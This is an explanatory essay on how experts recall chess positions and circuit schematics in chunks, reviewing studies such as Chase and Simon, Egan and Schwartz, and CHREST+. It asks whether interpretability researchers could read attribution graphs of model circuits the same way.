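# How experts read circuit schematics in chunks, and whether interpretability researchers could learn to read model circuits the same way

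## Chunks, schematics and graphs of a model's computation

People can hold only a few separate items in mind. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, often work from graphs with hundreds of nodes, and someone who reads the nodes one at a time will forget the first ones long before reaching the last. Experts in other fields cope rather well with a similar problem. A skilled electronics technician can look at a circuit schematic for a few seconds and then redraw much of it, and a chess master can reconstruct much of a 25-piece position after a similar glance.

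Psychologists explain the skill by chunking. A chunk is a group of elements that a person has learned to recognise and hold in memory as one unit. The letters N, A, S, A, B, B, C, U, S, B are hard to remember separately, but they are easier for anyone who knows the abbreviations NASA, BBC and USB. Those abbreviations are already in long-term memory, so short-term memory, which keeps things available for a few seconds, has to hold only three labels.

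Short-term memory can hold only a limited number of chunks. Gobet and Clarkson's *Chunks in expert memory* lists George Miller's 1956 estimate of about seven and two lower ones, Donald Broadbent's three from 1975 and Nelson Cowan's four from 2001. These estimates count chunks regardless of how many elements each contains, so a person who has learned larger chunks can hold more material within the same limit.

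### Electronic circuits and model circuits

A schematic is a drawing of an electronic circuit in which standard symbols are joined by lines for wires. Two short parallel lines stand for a capacitor, a component that stores charge. Components often form functional units, which are groups that do one job together. In a simple power supply, four diodes make up a rectifier, which turns alternating current into current that flows in one direction, and a capacitor after them acts as a filter, which smooths the voltage. Someone who has learned both patterns sees a rectifier and a filter where a beginner sees five symbols and some wires.

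In interpretability research, a "circuit" is the part of a neural network's computation that produces a given behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right city. Nobody designs these circuits in advance, as engineers design electronic ones. Their elements are usually features, which are directions or units inside the model that each respond to one recognisable kind of input or promote one kind of output. One feature might become active whenever a text mentions the Eiffel Tower, and another might raise the probability that the next word is "Paris".

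An attribution graph is a graph for one prompt whose nodes are mostly active features and whose edges show how much each contributes to the next. To make one, researchers first train a substitute for some of the model's internal layers. The substitute consists of a very large number of features, few of them active at any one word, and its training pushes it to reproduce the output of the layers it stands in for. The researchers then run a prompt, say "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and record the active features. They also freeze the parts of the computation that decide which words pass information to which other words, at the values those parts took on this prompt. With these frozen, the influence of one feature on another comes down to a multiplication, and the influences on any one feature simply add up. Apart from a constant, the total input to a feature $t$ is

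$$\sum_s a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of an earlier node $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the fixed weight between the two. Each product in the sum becomes one edge.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the Eiffel Tower feature has activity 4 and a weight of 1.5 to the "Paris" feature, a feature for the phrase "in the city of" has activity 2 and a weight of 1, and a third node contributes −1. The "Paris" feature then has incoming edges of 6, 2 and −1, which sum to 7. The whole graph runs from the words of the prompt to the candidates for the next word. It also has nodes for whatever the substitute failed to reproduce, which contribute to other nodes but have no readable meaning. Finally, researchers prune the graph by removing the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output, but hundreds of nodes often remain.

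Schematics and attribution graphs differ in ways that matter for transferring reading skill from one to the other. An edge in an attribution graph has a size and a sign, while a line in a schematic records only that two points are connected. An attribution graph also covers only a single prompt, whereas a schematic describes a device whatever signal it receives. Engineers choose the functional units of an electronic circuit and draw them with standard symbols, but a model's features come out of training, and people then have to work out what each one responds to.

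### Recall after five seconds

The method for studying chunks came from research on chess. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied how strong players think differently from weaker ones. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) reports that he found no large difference in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked. Masters thought about good moves, while weaker players spent their time analyzing bad ones.

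De Groot did find a difference in memory. He showed players a position from a master's game for about five seconds or less, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. His grandmasters and masters typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces on the right squares. ChessBase, a publisher of chess software, gives averages of 93% for grandmasters and masters, 72% for experts and 51% for ordinary club-class players. *A Chess-Position Memory Test (from Adriaan de Groot)* (2009) lists only four subjects: the grandmaster Max Euwe, de Groot himself (a weak master), one expert and one average player. It adds that later experimenters have repeated the general result many times.

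A recall score like this also includes some guesswork. De Groot pointed out that a person can get more than 44% of the pieces right without seeing the board, just by setting up the average position from master games. The class players' 51% is therefore not very impressive.

William Chase and Herbert Simon wanted to identify individual chunks. They tested only three people: a master, a good club player (class A in the American ranking) and a beginner. In the copying task, each player looked at a position on a board to his left and rebuilt it on an empty board in front of him, glancing across as often as he liked. Chase and Simon assumed that a player takes in one chunk per glance. They used videotape to time the gaps between pieces to a tenth of a second. When a player put down two pieces without looking back in between, the gap seldom exceeded two seconds. When he did look back, it averaged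 2.8 seconds for the master, 3.2 for the class A player and 3.5 for the beginner.

In the recall task, the players saw the position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. Chase and Simon had no glances to count here, so they used pauses to separate the chunks. They treated a piece placed within two seconds of the previous one as part of the same chunk, and a longer pause as the start of a new one.

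A cut-off like this could be arbitrary, so Chase and Simon checked it against the content of the chunks. For every two successive pieces, they noted whether one attacked or defended the other, whether they stood on neighbouring squares, and whether they shared a colour or a type. Pieces placed in quick succession tended to have several of these relations. Pieces separated by a long pause had them at roughly the rate of randomly chosen pairs, except that a player often resumed with a neighbouring piece that defended the last one or was defended by it. The pattern of relations within a single glance in the copying task correlated at .89 with the pattern for short pauses in the recall task, but at only .18 with the pattern for long pauses. Two different tasks gave much the same groups, which is good evidence that the pauses mark something real in the players' memory.

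Of the master's 77 chunks with two or more pieces, over three quarters belonged to three familiar types: chains of pawns, the usual defensive arrangement around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

On real middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly after the first look, the class A player eight and the beginner four. The master did much worse than de Groot's masters, probably because some positions were taken from the middle of an exchange of pieces. He complained that he could not get the "sense" of these. On nine new positions with no exchange under way, the master scored 81%, the class A player 49% and the beginner 33%.

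### Shuffled boards

A master might do well on this test because he has a good memory in general. To rule that out, Chase and Simon added a random control, in which they scattered the pieces from real positions over the board. All three players now did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, and playing strength made no difference. A better general memory would have helped the master on the shuffled boards too, so his advantage depended on arrangements that occur in real games and that he had met before.

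Experts recall random chess positions slightly better than weaker players do, though textbooks took the result to mean that the expert's advantage vanishes entirely on random material. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 chess experiments with a random control and a viewing time of ten seconds or less. The strongest group did better than the weakest on random boards in 12 of them. The exception was Chase and Simon's experiment, which had only one master. The individual studies had missed the effect because it is small and they had few subjects. An extra 400 points on the Elo scale, which rates competitive chess players, went with about one more piece recalled on a random board and about five more on a real one.

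Gobet and Simon thought masters recall random boards better than weaker players because shuffling leaves some familiar patterns by accident, and a person who knows more patterns will spot more of them. A computer program that stored chess patterns also recalled random boards better as its stock of patterns grew. They rejected the idea that masters guess more, since in their data masters put fewer wrong pieces on random boards than weaker players did.

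Experts also remember random material better than novices in fields other than chess. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) covers 55 experiments in fields that included music, sport and computer programming, and experts did better in 49 of them. In the 28 samples with enough data, expertise and recall correlated at .41. Small studies with weak results often go unpublished, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to .29, at which expertise would account for only about 8% of the variation in recall. The correlation was largest in music, at .69, probably because the musical tests used only five notes with nine possible places for each, so shuffling could not change the material much. The evidence on diagrams is thin. The analysis includes only one diagram study, which used shuffled labels. It was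 grouped with studies of taxi drivers and chemists, and the average correlation for that group was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

So the random control is still useful if we look at how much the experts' advantage shrinks. A large advantage on real material that becomes small on shuffled material suggests that experts have learned patterns. The advantage need not disappear entirely, because random arrangements still contain a few patterns that an expert knows.

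### How many chunks, and how large

Chase and Simon expected all players to recall about the same number of chunks, with the master's being larger. The master's first chunk on a middle-game board was indeed larger, averaging 3.8 pieces, against 2.6 for the class A player and 2.4 for the beginner. But he also recalled more chunks, 7.7 on average against 5.7 and 5.3, which did not fit the theory well because his memory for random boards had been no better than theirs.

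Gobet and Clarkson suspected that handling physical chess pieces distorted the measurement of chunks. A hand can hold only four or five pieces, so a player recalling a larger chunk has to pause to pick up more, and the pause makes one chunk look like two. They gave four masters, four intermediate club players and four novices the same tasks on a physical board and on a computer screen, where players placed each piece with a mouse click. The display did not affect the share of pieces recalled, but it did affect the size and number of chunks. On the screen, players at every level recalled fewer than three chunks per position, and the masters' largest chunk was about 15 pieces. On the physical board, the masters' largest chunk was half that size and the number of chunks was higher.

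| Study | Display | Chunks a master recalled per real position | Pieces in a master's largest chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chase and Simon | physical board | 7.7 (single pieces included) | 5 |
| Gobet and Clarkson | physical board | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Gobet and Clarkson | screen | under 3 | 14.8 |
| Gobet and Simon | screen | 4.0 | 11.2 |

The last row comes from an experiment with 25 players in Gobet and Simon's *Recall of random and distorted chess positions* (1996). Its masters recalled four chunks on a screen, where hand size has no effect, which is a reason for some caution about the lowest counts. Gobet and Clarkson argue that the true limit could be nearer two than Cowan's four, but twelve players are too few to settle the question.

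Some of the disagreement comes from the pause rule. Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, tried a rule that ignores time. They had people recall the same position repeatedly, and counted pieces as a chunk if they were recalled together in two attempts with no others in between. One participant recalled six pieces as a block both times, but the two-second rule split them into three chunks because he was slow to place a king and a rook. Across their 25 rated players, the size of the largest chunk still increased with skill.

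Asking people to mark their chunks does not work well either. When Gobet and Clarkson's players drew rings round the pieces they felt belonged together, the rings on real positions held 3.9 pieces on average, while the chunks from the copying task held 9.8. Most rings fell inside a chunk, but only about a third of the chunks matched a ring. The players were probably bored, since this was the last task of the session and covered 28 positions, but the gap is still a reason not to treat the groups people draw on a diagram as the groups they hold in memory.

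Together, the chess studies suggest that a strong player holds two to five chunks from a brief look, and that the largest may contain ten to fifteen pieces. Groups that large probably include what Gobet and Simon call templates, familiar patterns with open slots for the details that vary. Most of the master's advantage comes from having larger chunks, since the number of chunks varies less with skill than their size does.

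The other number people quote from this work is how many chunks a chess master has in long-term memory. In 1973 Simon, with Chase and with Kevin Gilmartin, proposed about 50,000, roughly the number of words a college-educated person knows. They meant this as an order of magnitude. The psychologist Dennis Holding thought it far too high. The total falls by half if the same chunk serves for White's and Black's versions of a formation, and further if a chunk can be recognised anywhere on the board.

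Gobet and Simon tested this with mirror images. They flipped positions top to bottom, so that White's formations became Black's, or left to right, which moves a formation to a part of the board where it seldom occurs. Flipping preserves all the relations between the pieces, so a player whose chunks ignore location should recall flipped positions just as well. Masters recalled 77% of the pieces when the left and right sides were in their usual places and 63% when they were swapped. In a computer model that stored each pattern with its exact squares, recall fell by about as much as the players' did on average. These results are evidence against the idea that chunks ignore location. They are much weaker evidence against Holding's point about colour, since the players did not do reliably worse on boards that were only flipped top to bottom. The experiment removed one argument for a smaller number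 of chunks, but it didn't count them, so 50,000 remains a plausible guess.

Location also makes chess harder to compare with diagrams. A castled king nearly always stands on one of a few of the board's 64 squares, but a rectifier can appear anywhere on a page, and so can a group of features in an attribution graph.

### Recall and understanding

All of these experiments measure how much of a display people can reconstruct from memory. Chess players are trying to find good moves, and the link between recall and finding good moves is mostly inferred. Chase and Simon propose that a master who recognises a chunk also recalls what to do about it, which would explain why de Groot's masters thought of good moves without searching further than other players. That is plausible, but a recall test does not measure it. Chase and Simon's master recognised the game behind four of the nine new positions,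 each within a second, but recalled those positions hardly any better than the other five (83% against 79%). Knowing which game he was looking at must have been useful to him as a player, yet it barely affected his recall score. Gobet and Simon accept that finding out how general the knowledge behind a chunk is would require tasks other than recall.

The distinction between recall and understanding matters more for diagrams, because people rarely need to redraw them from memory. A technician has the schematic on the bench, and a researcher has the attribution graph on the screen. They need to follow how one part affects another and predict what will change if a part fails or somebody removes it. A person might remember every symbol of a power supply and still not know why its output ripples when the filter capacitor goes bad. Chunks may also help understanding in the same way they help recall,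 by letting a reader reason about a rectifier and a filter instead of five components. The experiments on technicians and other diagram readers have to settle whether chunking lets a person understand larger diagrams or only recall more of them.

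## Electronics technicians recalling schematics after a brief look

Egan and Schwartz (1979), in *Chunking in Recall of Symbolic Drawings*, applied the recall method from chess research to circuit schematics in three experiments with technicians, novices and students. Later papers on diagram reading cite the study as evidence that technicians chunk schematics.

Schematics have an advantage over chess positions for studying chunking. Chase and Simon had to infer from a player's glances and pauses which pieces he saw as a group. With a schematic, an engineer can say beforehand which symbols belong together, because their components do a job together. Egan and Schwartz's example is a power supply with four functional units. These are a source that supplies alternating current, a rectifier, a filter, and a regulator that holds the output voltage steady when the input or the load changes. A technician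 who chunks by function should recall the rectifier's symbols together, then the filter's, and should rarely jump between the two.

### One technician and 36 drawings

The first experiment had a single subject, a technician with more than 25 years' experience. He circled the functional units in the drawings, which gave Egan and Schwartz a set of groups that did not depend on his recall. Three months later he looked at each of 36 drawings for ten seconds and rebuilt it from memory. The delay made it unlikely that he was just remembering his own circles.

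The technician correctly recalled an average of 10.4 symbols per drawing, or 58%, so a typical drawing had about 18 symbols. The gap between two symbols recalled in a row averaged 5.0 seconds when they came from the same functional unit and 5.8 seconds when they came from different units.

The difference is in the direction chunking predicts, but it is small. Chase and Simon could separate chunks with a two-second cut-off, but the gaps here averaged 5.0 and 5.8 seconds, and the two kinds probably overlap too much for any cut-off to work. The circles were therefore needed to show where one group ended and the next began.

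The long gaps also mean that the technician can't have been recalling the drawing straight from short-term memory. At five seconds or more per symbol, ten symbols take nearly a minute, far longer than short-term memory lasts without rehearsal. He may have been repeating the names of the units still to come, and may also have been working out what such a drawing ought to contain.

The sizes and numbers of the technician's groups also raise the possibility that some groups were linked in his memory. He recalled about 5.4 groups per drawing. The early ones were the largest, averaging 3.19 symbols, and the last ones averaged 1.82, so some were single symbols. Chess masters also tend to start with their largest chunks, but 5.4 is well above the three or fewer that Gobet and Clarkson mostly found in chess. Links between groups could explain the difference. If he held the label "power supply", he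 could use it to recall the source, rectifier, filter and regulator one after another, and the four groups would take up only one place in short-term memory.

All of this comes from one man, and there was nobody less skilled to compare him with. His results can show that recall organised by functional units is possible, but not that it is typical of technicians or that it comes from skill.

### Six technicians and six novices

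The second experiment added that comparison. Six skilled technicians and six novices did three tasks. They recalled meaningful drawings, recalled drawings with the same kinds of symbols in shuffled positions (the random control), and filled in the symbols of a drawing they had never seen, given only its wires (the construction task).

The technicians recalled more of the meaningful drawings than the novices did, but not more of the shuffled ones, so better general memory does not explain their lead. They also beat the novices on the construction task, by about the same margin as on recall.

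Twelve people are too few to show that the technicians had no advantage on shuffled drawings, although the result looks like the textbook version of the chess finding, in which the expert's advantage vanishes on random material. Even if expertise helped as much with shuffled schematics as Sala and Gobet found it does on average across fields, an experiment with twelve people would detect the effect only about one time in four, by a standard approximation, or about one time in seven if their lower, corrected estimate is right. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a small advantage. Sala and Gobet's averages don't settle the question either, because the 28 samples behind them do not include Egan and Schwartz's.

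### Invented groups

To test whether the technicians were recalling functional units, Egan and Schwartz also scored everyone's recall against the groups that the technician in the first experiment had circled. By this measure, the technicians' lead over the novices depended on the size of the group, as chunking predicts. If technicians recall a functional unit as one item, they should be especially good at recalling larger groups whole, while novices have to remember each symbol separately and will often forget one.

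The components of a functional unit usually sit next to each other on the page. Anyone who redraws a schematic from one side to the other will place neighbouring symbols one after the other, and will appear to be recalling functional units even if they don't know what a rectifier is. A technician who remembers more symbols will also complete more groups of any kind.

To deal with this, Egan and Schwartz rescored the same recall using invented groups of neighbouring symbols in place of the circled ones, and the interaction disappeared. If the technicians had merely been recalling neighbours together, the invented groups should have produced about the same interaction as the real ones. This is the study's best evidence that function, and not just position on the page, shaped what the technicians recalled.

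The analysis has two weaknesses. First, an interaction that is statistically reliable under one scoring but not the other does not prove that the two scorings differ, and with six people in each group, a modest change in the data could move a result across the threshold for significance. Second, the analysis doesn't show when the grouping happened. A technician might have seen the filter as a unit during the ten seconds of looking, or he might have remembered only that there was a filter and filled in its usual parts while rebuilding the drawing. Either would give better recall for functional units than for invented ones.

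### How much of the lead was guessing

The construction task makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. Someone who knows electronics can infer a lot from the wires alone. Engineers often draw a rectifier with four diodes as a diamond, so a diamond of four gaps near the source almost certainly held diodes. A gap in a branch that runs from the supply line to ground just after the diamond probably held a filter capacitor. A novice can't make these inferences, but might still get some gaps right by filling every one with the most common symbol.

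A simple formula shows how guessing feeds into a recall score. Let $g$ be the share of symbols that a person can fill in correctly without having seen the drawing, and let $m$ be the share that he really remembers. If he guesses whenever he does not remember, his recall score $r$ is

$$r = m + (1 - m)\,g$$

and solving for memory gives

$$m = \frac{r - g}{1 - g}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that technicians score 70% on recall and 50% on construction, while novices score 45% and 25%. The technicians lead by 25 points on both tasks, which is the pattern Egan and Schwartz found. The formula gives $m = 0.2/0.5 = 40\%$ for the technicians and $0.2/0.75 \approx 27\%$ for the novices. The technicians still remember more, but their lead is about 13 points, roughly half their lead on recall. Subtracting the construction score from the recall score would give 20 points for both groups, and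 so no difference in memory.

The formula probably still overestimates how much the technicians remember, because it assumes that people guess only as well during recall as they do on a drawing they have never seen. A technician who remembers two parts of a regulator can guess the third more easily than someone who has only the wires, so his guesses during recall should be better than his construction score suggests.

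Guessing is much less of a problem in chess. If we take de Groot's 44% as the guessing score, correcting for guessing lowers the recall of grandmasters and masters from 93% to about 88% and that of class players from 51% to about 13%, so a very large gap remains. Sala and Gobet also describe an analysis by Neil Charness and Richard Schultetus (1999), which took account of wrongly placed pieces and still found that expert players did better than novices. The second experiment on schematics has no comparable analysis. Its results are compatible with technicians remembering far more than novices, but also with them remembering slightly more and guessing very well.

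A technician who can fill in a drawing from its wires by informed guessing knows a lot about how electronic circuits are put together, and that knowledge is useful when working from a drawing. But because technicians can guess this way, a recall score can't be used to determine how many patterns they have stored or how large those patterns are.

### More time, larger groups

In the third experiment, 24 students studied drawings for 5, 10 or 15 seconds before recalling them. The groups they recalled grew in size with study time, from 1.9 symbols to 2.1 and then 2.2, but the number of groups did not increase.

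This result is hard to explain with the simplest version of chunking, in which a person recognises patterns he has already learned and stores one label for each. Because the contents of each pattern are fixed, someone with ten more seconds should be able to find more patterns of the same size. With more time, the students instead recalled larger patterns, but did not recall a greater number of them.

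The simple version could still hold if the students' short-term memory was already full after five seconds. With more time, they could then improve the groups they had but not add new ones. Templates would allow this, since a person can use the extra seconds to fill a template's open slots. *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, a study of chess recall by Gobet and Simon (2000), uses templates to explain how strong players recall so much from a short look.

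The students may also have been learning new groups as they looked. Sala and Gobet say that predictions from chunking apply mainly to viewing times below about eight to ten seconds, because a person needs roughly that long to store a new chunk in long-term memory. Two of the three study times were at or above this limit, as was the ten-second look in the first experiment. The chess experiments used five-second looks, which were below it.

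Tripling the study time made the groups only about 16% larger, or 0.3 of a symbol. The averages also describe students who mostly recalled single symbols and pairs, and a pair is the smallest possible group of several symbols. I would not base a theory of expert memory on these averages.

### Seeing the parts or naming the whole

Egan and Schwartz thought that perceptual chunks were at most part of the explanation. On the perceptual account, a technician looks at a few symbols, recognises them as a filter, and stores the label "filter" in short-term memory. He builds up the drawing from such pieces and may never need to know what the whole device is. Egan and Schwartz proposed a conceptual account that starts with the whole device. Skilled technicians know what kind of circuit they are looking at after a few seconds. On this account, a technician who has recognised a power supply uses the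 name to generate the parts it should have, and tests each one against what he remembers seeing.

A technician who recognizes a schematic as a power supply only has to remember the details he can't infer from that name. He knows, for example, that a power supply needs a rectifier, and that a rectifier may have one, two or four diodes. A vague memory of a diamond shape is therefore enough for him to pick the four-diode version, without remembering each diode separately.

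This fits several of the results fairly well. It explains how the first technician could keep recalling groups for nearly a minute and recall more of them than short-term memory should hold. It also explains why the students' groups got larger but not more numerous, if the type of circuit fixes the list of units and extra study time helps people confirm more parts of each. And it predicts that technicians will do well on the construction task, where they can work out the type from the wires and generate the parts as before.

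The conceptual account of recall differs from informed guessing only in that the technician checks each component he generates, such as a capacitor, against his memory before drawing it. Both processes would produce the same drawing of a typical schematic. They would differ on an unusual one, such as a power supply with a coil where most designs have a resistor. A technician who only guesses should draw the resistor, while one who checks should notice that it is wrong.

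*Five Seconds or Sixty?* objects that theories based on high-level descriptions can't explain why chess masters recall random positions better than weaker players do, since a shuffled board has no overall type to name. Sala and Gobet extend the argument to other fields. It is weaker against Egan and Schwartz, whose technicians had no advantage on shuffled drawings. But their experiment was too small to rule out a modest advantage. If a larger one found it, technicians would need some small perceptual chunks as well as the names of whole devices. They could use both, since a technician presumably has to recognise a few parts before he can tell that he is looking at a power supply.

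The data rule out better general memory as the reason the technicians recalled more, and make it unlikely that nearness on the page is enough to explain it. They don't show whether the chunks were perceptual or conceptual, and the technicians may have guessed a good deal.

### Later work

Later authors have tended to cite the study for less cautious conclusions. *Problem Solving with Diagrams*, by Lane, Cheng and Gobet, lists it with Chase and Simon's work as a source for the perceptual chunking theory, although Egan and Schwartz argued for the conceptual account. Vicente's *Memory recall in a process control system* (1992) includes it among the replications of the chess result, which is fair for the meaningful and shuffled drawings but leaves out the construction task. Vicente's own experiment, on people watching a simulated industrial plant, used a scoring method that would have helped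 with schematics. He scored how closely a person's recall matched the display, and separately whether the recalled values made sense together. A technician who drew a sensible power supply with the wrong filter would lose marks only on the first score.

No direct replication with technicians and schematics seems to exist. In the closest later study, *Knowledge Representation in Engineering Design* (2003), Moss, Kotovsky and Cagan compared how first-year and final-year engineering students recalled devices. The first-year students made more errors, mostly because they misremembered the connections between components. Final-year students more often recalled a device by following the flow of power from one component to the next. More experienced students also used larger chunks and agreed more about what belonged in a chunk.

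These results agree with Egan and Schwartz's main finding that people with more training recall a device in larger groups. They also cover connections, whereas Egan and Schwartz reported counts of symbols. However, Moss and colleagues published only a one-page summary without figures for any of these effects. Their most experienced subjects were still students, though they planned to extend the work to professional engineers.

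Their finding on agreement bears on a weakness in the earlier study, which scored everyone by the groups one technician had circled. If experienced people largely agree about the groups, another technician's circles would have given similar results. But if agreement grows with experience, one expert's groups will fit other experts better than they fit novices. A novice might group symbols differently, by shape for instance, and the scoring would break his groups into pieces. The technicians' larger groups could then be partly a product of the scoring method.

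The repeated-recall method that Gong and colleagues used in chess avoids this because it finds each person's own groups. The groups were stable, and 93% of those found by comparing the first two attempts appeared again when the researchers compared the first with the fifth. The method also ignores speed, which they consider important to do with older people because they respond more slowly. That would matter for a technician with 25 years of experience. But the method would not remove guessing, because a technician who fills in the same standard filter on both attempts will seem to have a chunk whether or not he remembers the filter.

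Egan and Schwartz recommended a recognition test, which controls for guessing better than a recall test does. The experimenter shows a drawing, then shows either the same drawing or a near copy with one detail changed, and asks whether it is the same. If both versions are equally plausible, knowing what such drawings usually contain doesn't help. *Expert-Novice Differences on a Recognition Memory Test of Physics Diagrams* (2007) used specially made pairs of diagrams in this way to test physics experts and people who had not taken college physics. The experts were more likely to have stored the features that mattered to the physics, but in some cases the novices had stored features that the experts had not.

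This supports the idea that experts take in a diagram differently, not only that they fill in the gaps better afterwards. It also shows that an expert who attends to what usually matters can miss a detail that a novice notices. The diagrams were simple physics diagrams, so it is unclear how much of the technicians' advantage on schematics would remain under the same test.

### From 29 symbols to larger drawings

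The largest drawing in Egan and Schwartz's experiments had 29 symbols, and people recalled symbols in groups of two or three. Chunks that small do not help much with larger drawings. An attribution graph with 200 nodes would still contain 67 to 100 chunks, far more than anyone can hold in mind at once. If each chunk held ten to fifteen nodes, as many as the pieces in chess players' largest chunks, there would be 13 to 20.

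The conceptual account is more encouraging, because a technician can use a name like "power supply" to organise several groups at once. But it depends on drawings coming in familiar types, which engineers designed, named and taught to the technicians. If the conceptual account is right, researchers who read attribution graphs would need to learn types of whole graphs as well as small recurring patterns, and it isn't obvious that the graphs fall into types.

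Egan and Schwartz also measured only how much of a drawing people could reconstruct. In the three experiments, they never asked participants what a device was for or what would happen if one of its parts failed. The construction task, which they used to measure guessing, probably comes closest to measuring understanding, because a technician who fills in a missing capacitor from the wires alone has to know something about why a capacitor belongs there.

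## Learning to divide a circuit diagram into groups

Egan and Schwartz's technicians had learned their functional units long before the recall experiments, so those experiments could not show how the learning happened. Peter Lane, Peter Cheng and Fernand Gobet, then at the University of Nottingham, studied the start of that learning. They taught six people a new way to solve electric circuit problems and wrote a computer program that learned from the same problems. The participants worked out an answer from each schematic instead of redrawing it from memory, so the study concerns the groups people form when they use a diagram.

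### A box for each resistor

The method uses Cheng's AVOW (amps, volts, ohms, watts) diagrams, which draw each resistor, a component that limits current, as a rectangle. The rectangle's width represents the current through the resistor, and its height represents the voltage across it. The slope of the diagonal is therefore voltage divided by current, which is the resistance by Ohm's law, and the area is voltage times current, which is the power the resistor uses.

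Resistors in parallel connect the same two points, so they have the same voltage across them and their boxes go side by side with equal heights. Resistors in series follow one another along a single path, so they carry the same current and their boxes are stacked with equal widths. A diagram that follows these rules also obeys Kirchhoff's laws, by which currents add up at a junction and voltages add up along a path. The finished diagram must be a rectangle without gaps or overlaps, and this rectangle is itself the box for the single resistor that would draw the same current from the battery.

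Suppose a 12-volt battery drives two 1-ohm resistors in parallel, A and B, followed by a third 1-ohm resistor, C, in series. How much current does the battery supply?

A resistance of 1 ohm makes height equal to width, so every box is a square. A and B have the same height, so each has side $s$, and together they are $2s$ wide. C is as wide as A and B together, so its side is $2s$. The whole diagram is therefore $3s$ tall, and since its height stands for 12 volts, $s$ is 4. The width is $2s$, so the battery supplies 8 amps.

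| Box | Width (current) | Height (voltage) | Area (power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 amps | 4 volts | 16 watts |
| B | 4 amps | 4 volts | 16 watts |
| C | 8 amps | 8 volts | 64 watts |
| Whole diagram | 8 amps | 12 volts | 96 watts |

Lane and colleagues describe three people who solved the same problem by drawing this diagram in different orders. One drew the squares one at a time, starting at the top left. Another drew the three diagonals first, then the sides. The third drew a vertical line 12 units long for the battery's voltage, added two more lines that fixed the size of everything else, and then completed the boxes. The third person seems to have had the shape of the whole answer in mind from the start, while the first may have needed to think about only one resistor at a time.

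### Six people and nine resistors

Lane, Cheng and Gobet (2001), in *Learning Perceptual Chunks for Problem Decomposition*, tested six people, two of whom had taken A-level physics, a British course for ages 16 to 18. After 15 minutes of training, they drew AVOW diagrams for 30 schematics of increasing difficulty, with up to 12 resistors, and saw the correct diagram after each attempt. They drew with a mouse on an electronic sketchpad that recorded the time of every action.

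Lane and colleagues inferred groups from pauses, as Chase and Simon had done in chess. But chess players rebuilt the position they had looked at, whereas these participants looked at a schematic and drew their solution. Their pauses are therefore direct evidence of how they grouped the solution, but only indirect evidence of how they grouped the schematic, through the match between boxes and resistors. The researchers counted a gap as a pause if it was prominently longer than the gaps before and after it, rather than using a fixed cut-off such as two seconds. This suits people who draw at different speeds, but it leaves some room for judgement.

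The detailed results come from one schematic with nine resistors, the last of the ordinary problems. The participants drew their solutions in bursts, and each person's bursts covered much the same parts of the diagram. One person started from the right and another from the left, and the second took much longer. A third drew complete boxes in a steady sequence but still paused between the same groups. The abstract says that people divided each circuit into similar groups, but the paper presents data only for this one.

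### How CHREST+ learns a chunk

The program, CHREST+, extends CHREST, which Gobet and Simon used to simulate chess players' memory. *Predicting Perceptual Chunks with a Computational Model of Problem Solving with Diagrams* (Lane, Gobet and Cheng, 2000) describes most fully how CHREST+ works.

CHREST+ views a diagram through a simulated eye that covers a small area at a time and moves by a simple routine, such as top to bottom or along a line. The input already describes resistors and their connections, so the program does not have to find the symbols in an image. At this stage it ignores sizes and records only how the parts connect.

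The program's long-term memory is a tree with a chunk stored at each node. A pattern from the eye enters at the root, and each branch carries a test, such as whether the pattern contains two resistors in parallel. If the pattern passes, it moves along that branch to the next node. When no further test applies, the program retrieves the chunk at the node the pattern has reached.

The program then compares the pattern with the stored chunk. If they agree, it adds any missing details to the chunk. If they conflict, it adds a new branch at that point, with a test based on the part that did not match. The branch ends in an empty point, which later patterns fill in. As a result, small, common patterns tend to sit near the root and larger ones further out.

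The eye covers little at a time, so the program builds larger chunks across several looks. Its short-term memory has four slots, one of which holds the largest chunk found so far. After each look, the program combines the new chunk with this one and sends the result through the tree as if the eye had seen it all at once.

During training, the program CHREST+ receives a schematic and then its correct AVOW diagram. When its short-term memory contains a chunk from each, it links the two in long-term memory. This connects a group of resistors to the arrangement of boxes that solves it.

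The three-resistor circuit shows how this works on a new problem. Suppose the tree has a chunk for two resistors in parallel, linked to two boxes side by side. The eye picks up A and B, and the program retrieves that chunk. The eye then moves to C, and the program looks for a chunk with all three. If it finds one, it looks for a larger one. Otherwise, it draws the boxes for A and B and starts again from C. When a chunk has no linked solution, the program goes back up the tree and uses the solution of a smaller chunk on the same path. The researchers wrote the routines that fit each new set of boxes into the growing diagram by hand, rather than having the program learn them, and compare these routines to the basic training that participants received.

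CHREST+ solves problems without general rules. ACT-R and Soar, two older computer models of human thinking, store if-then rules with variables, so they can apply a rule to a case with unfamiliar details. The CHREST+ approach is simple and fast, but the program can deal with a new schematic only if it finds familiar parts in it.

### Did the participants learn the groups?

CHREST+ trained on the same sequence of schematics as the participants. By the nine-resistor problem it had 72 chunks, 42 for schematics and 30 for AVOW diagrams, with 11 links between the two kinds. It divided the nine resistors into four chunks, an average of just over two resistors each. The students in Egan and Schwartz's third experiment recalled groups of about the same size.

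If the participants used the same four chunks, each of them should have paused before each chunk, for a total of 24 pauses. Lane and colleagues found 17 clear ones. They also counted two chunks that came at the very start of a drawing, where the pause merged with the time taken to begin, which gives 19 matches out of 24, or 79%. The participants also made 12 pauses that the chunks don't explain, but nearly all of these came at the start, while outlining the diagram or while adding labels.

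The six people paused before 29 of their 104 drawing actions, so random pauses would have matched only about seven of the 24 predictions, compared with the 19 that people's actual pauses matched. Lane and colleagues attribute the five predicted pauses that didn't occur to planning. A person can work out two chunks and then draw both, whereas CHREST+ draws each chunk as soon as it finds it.

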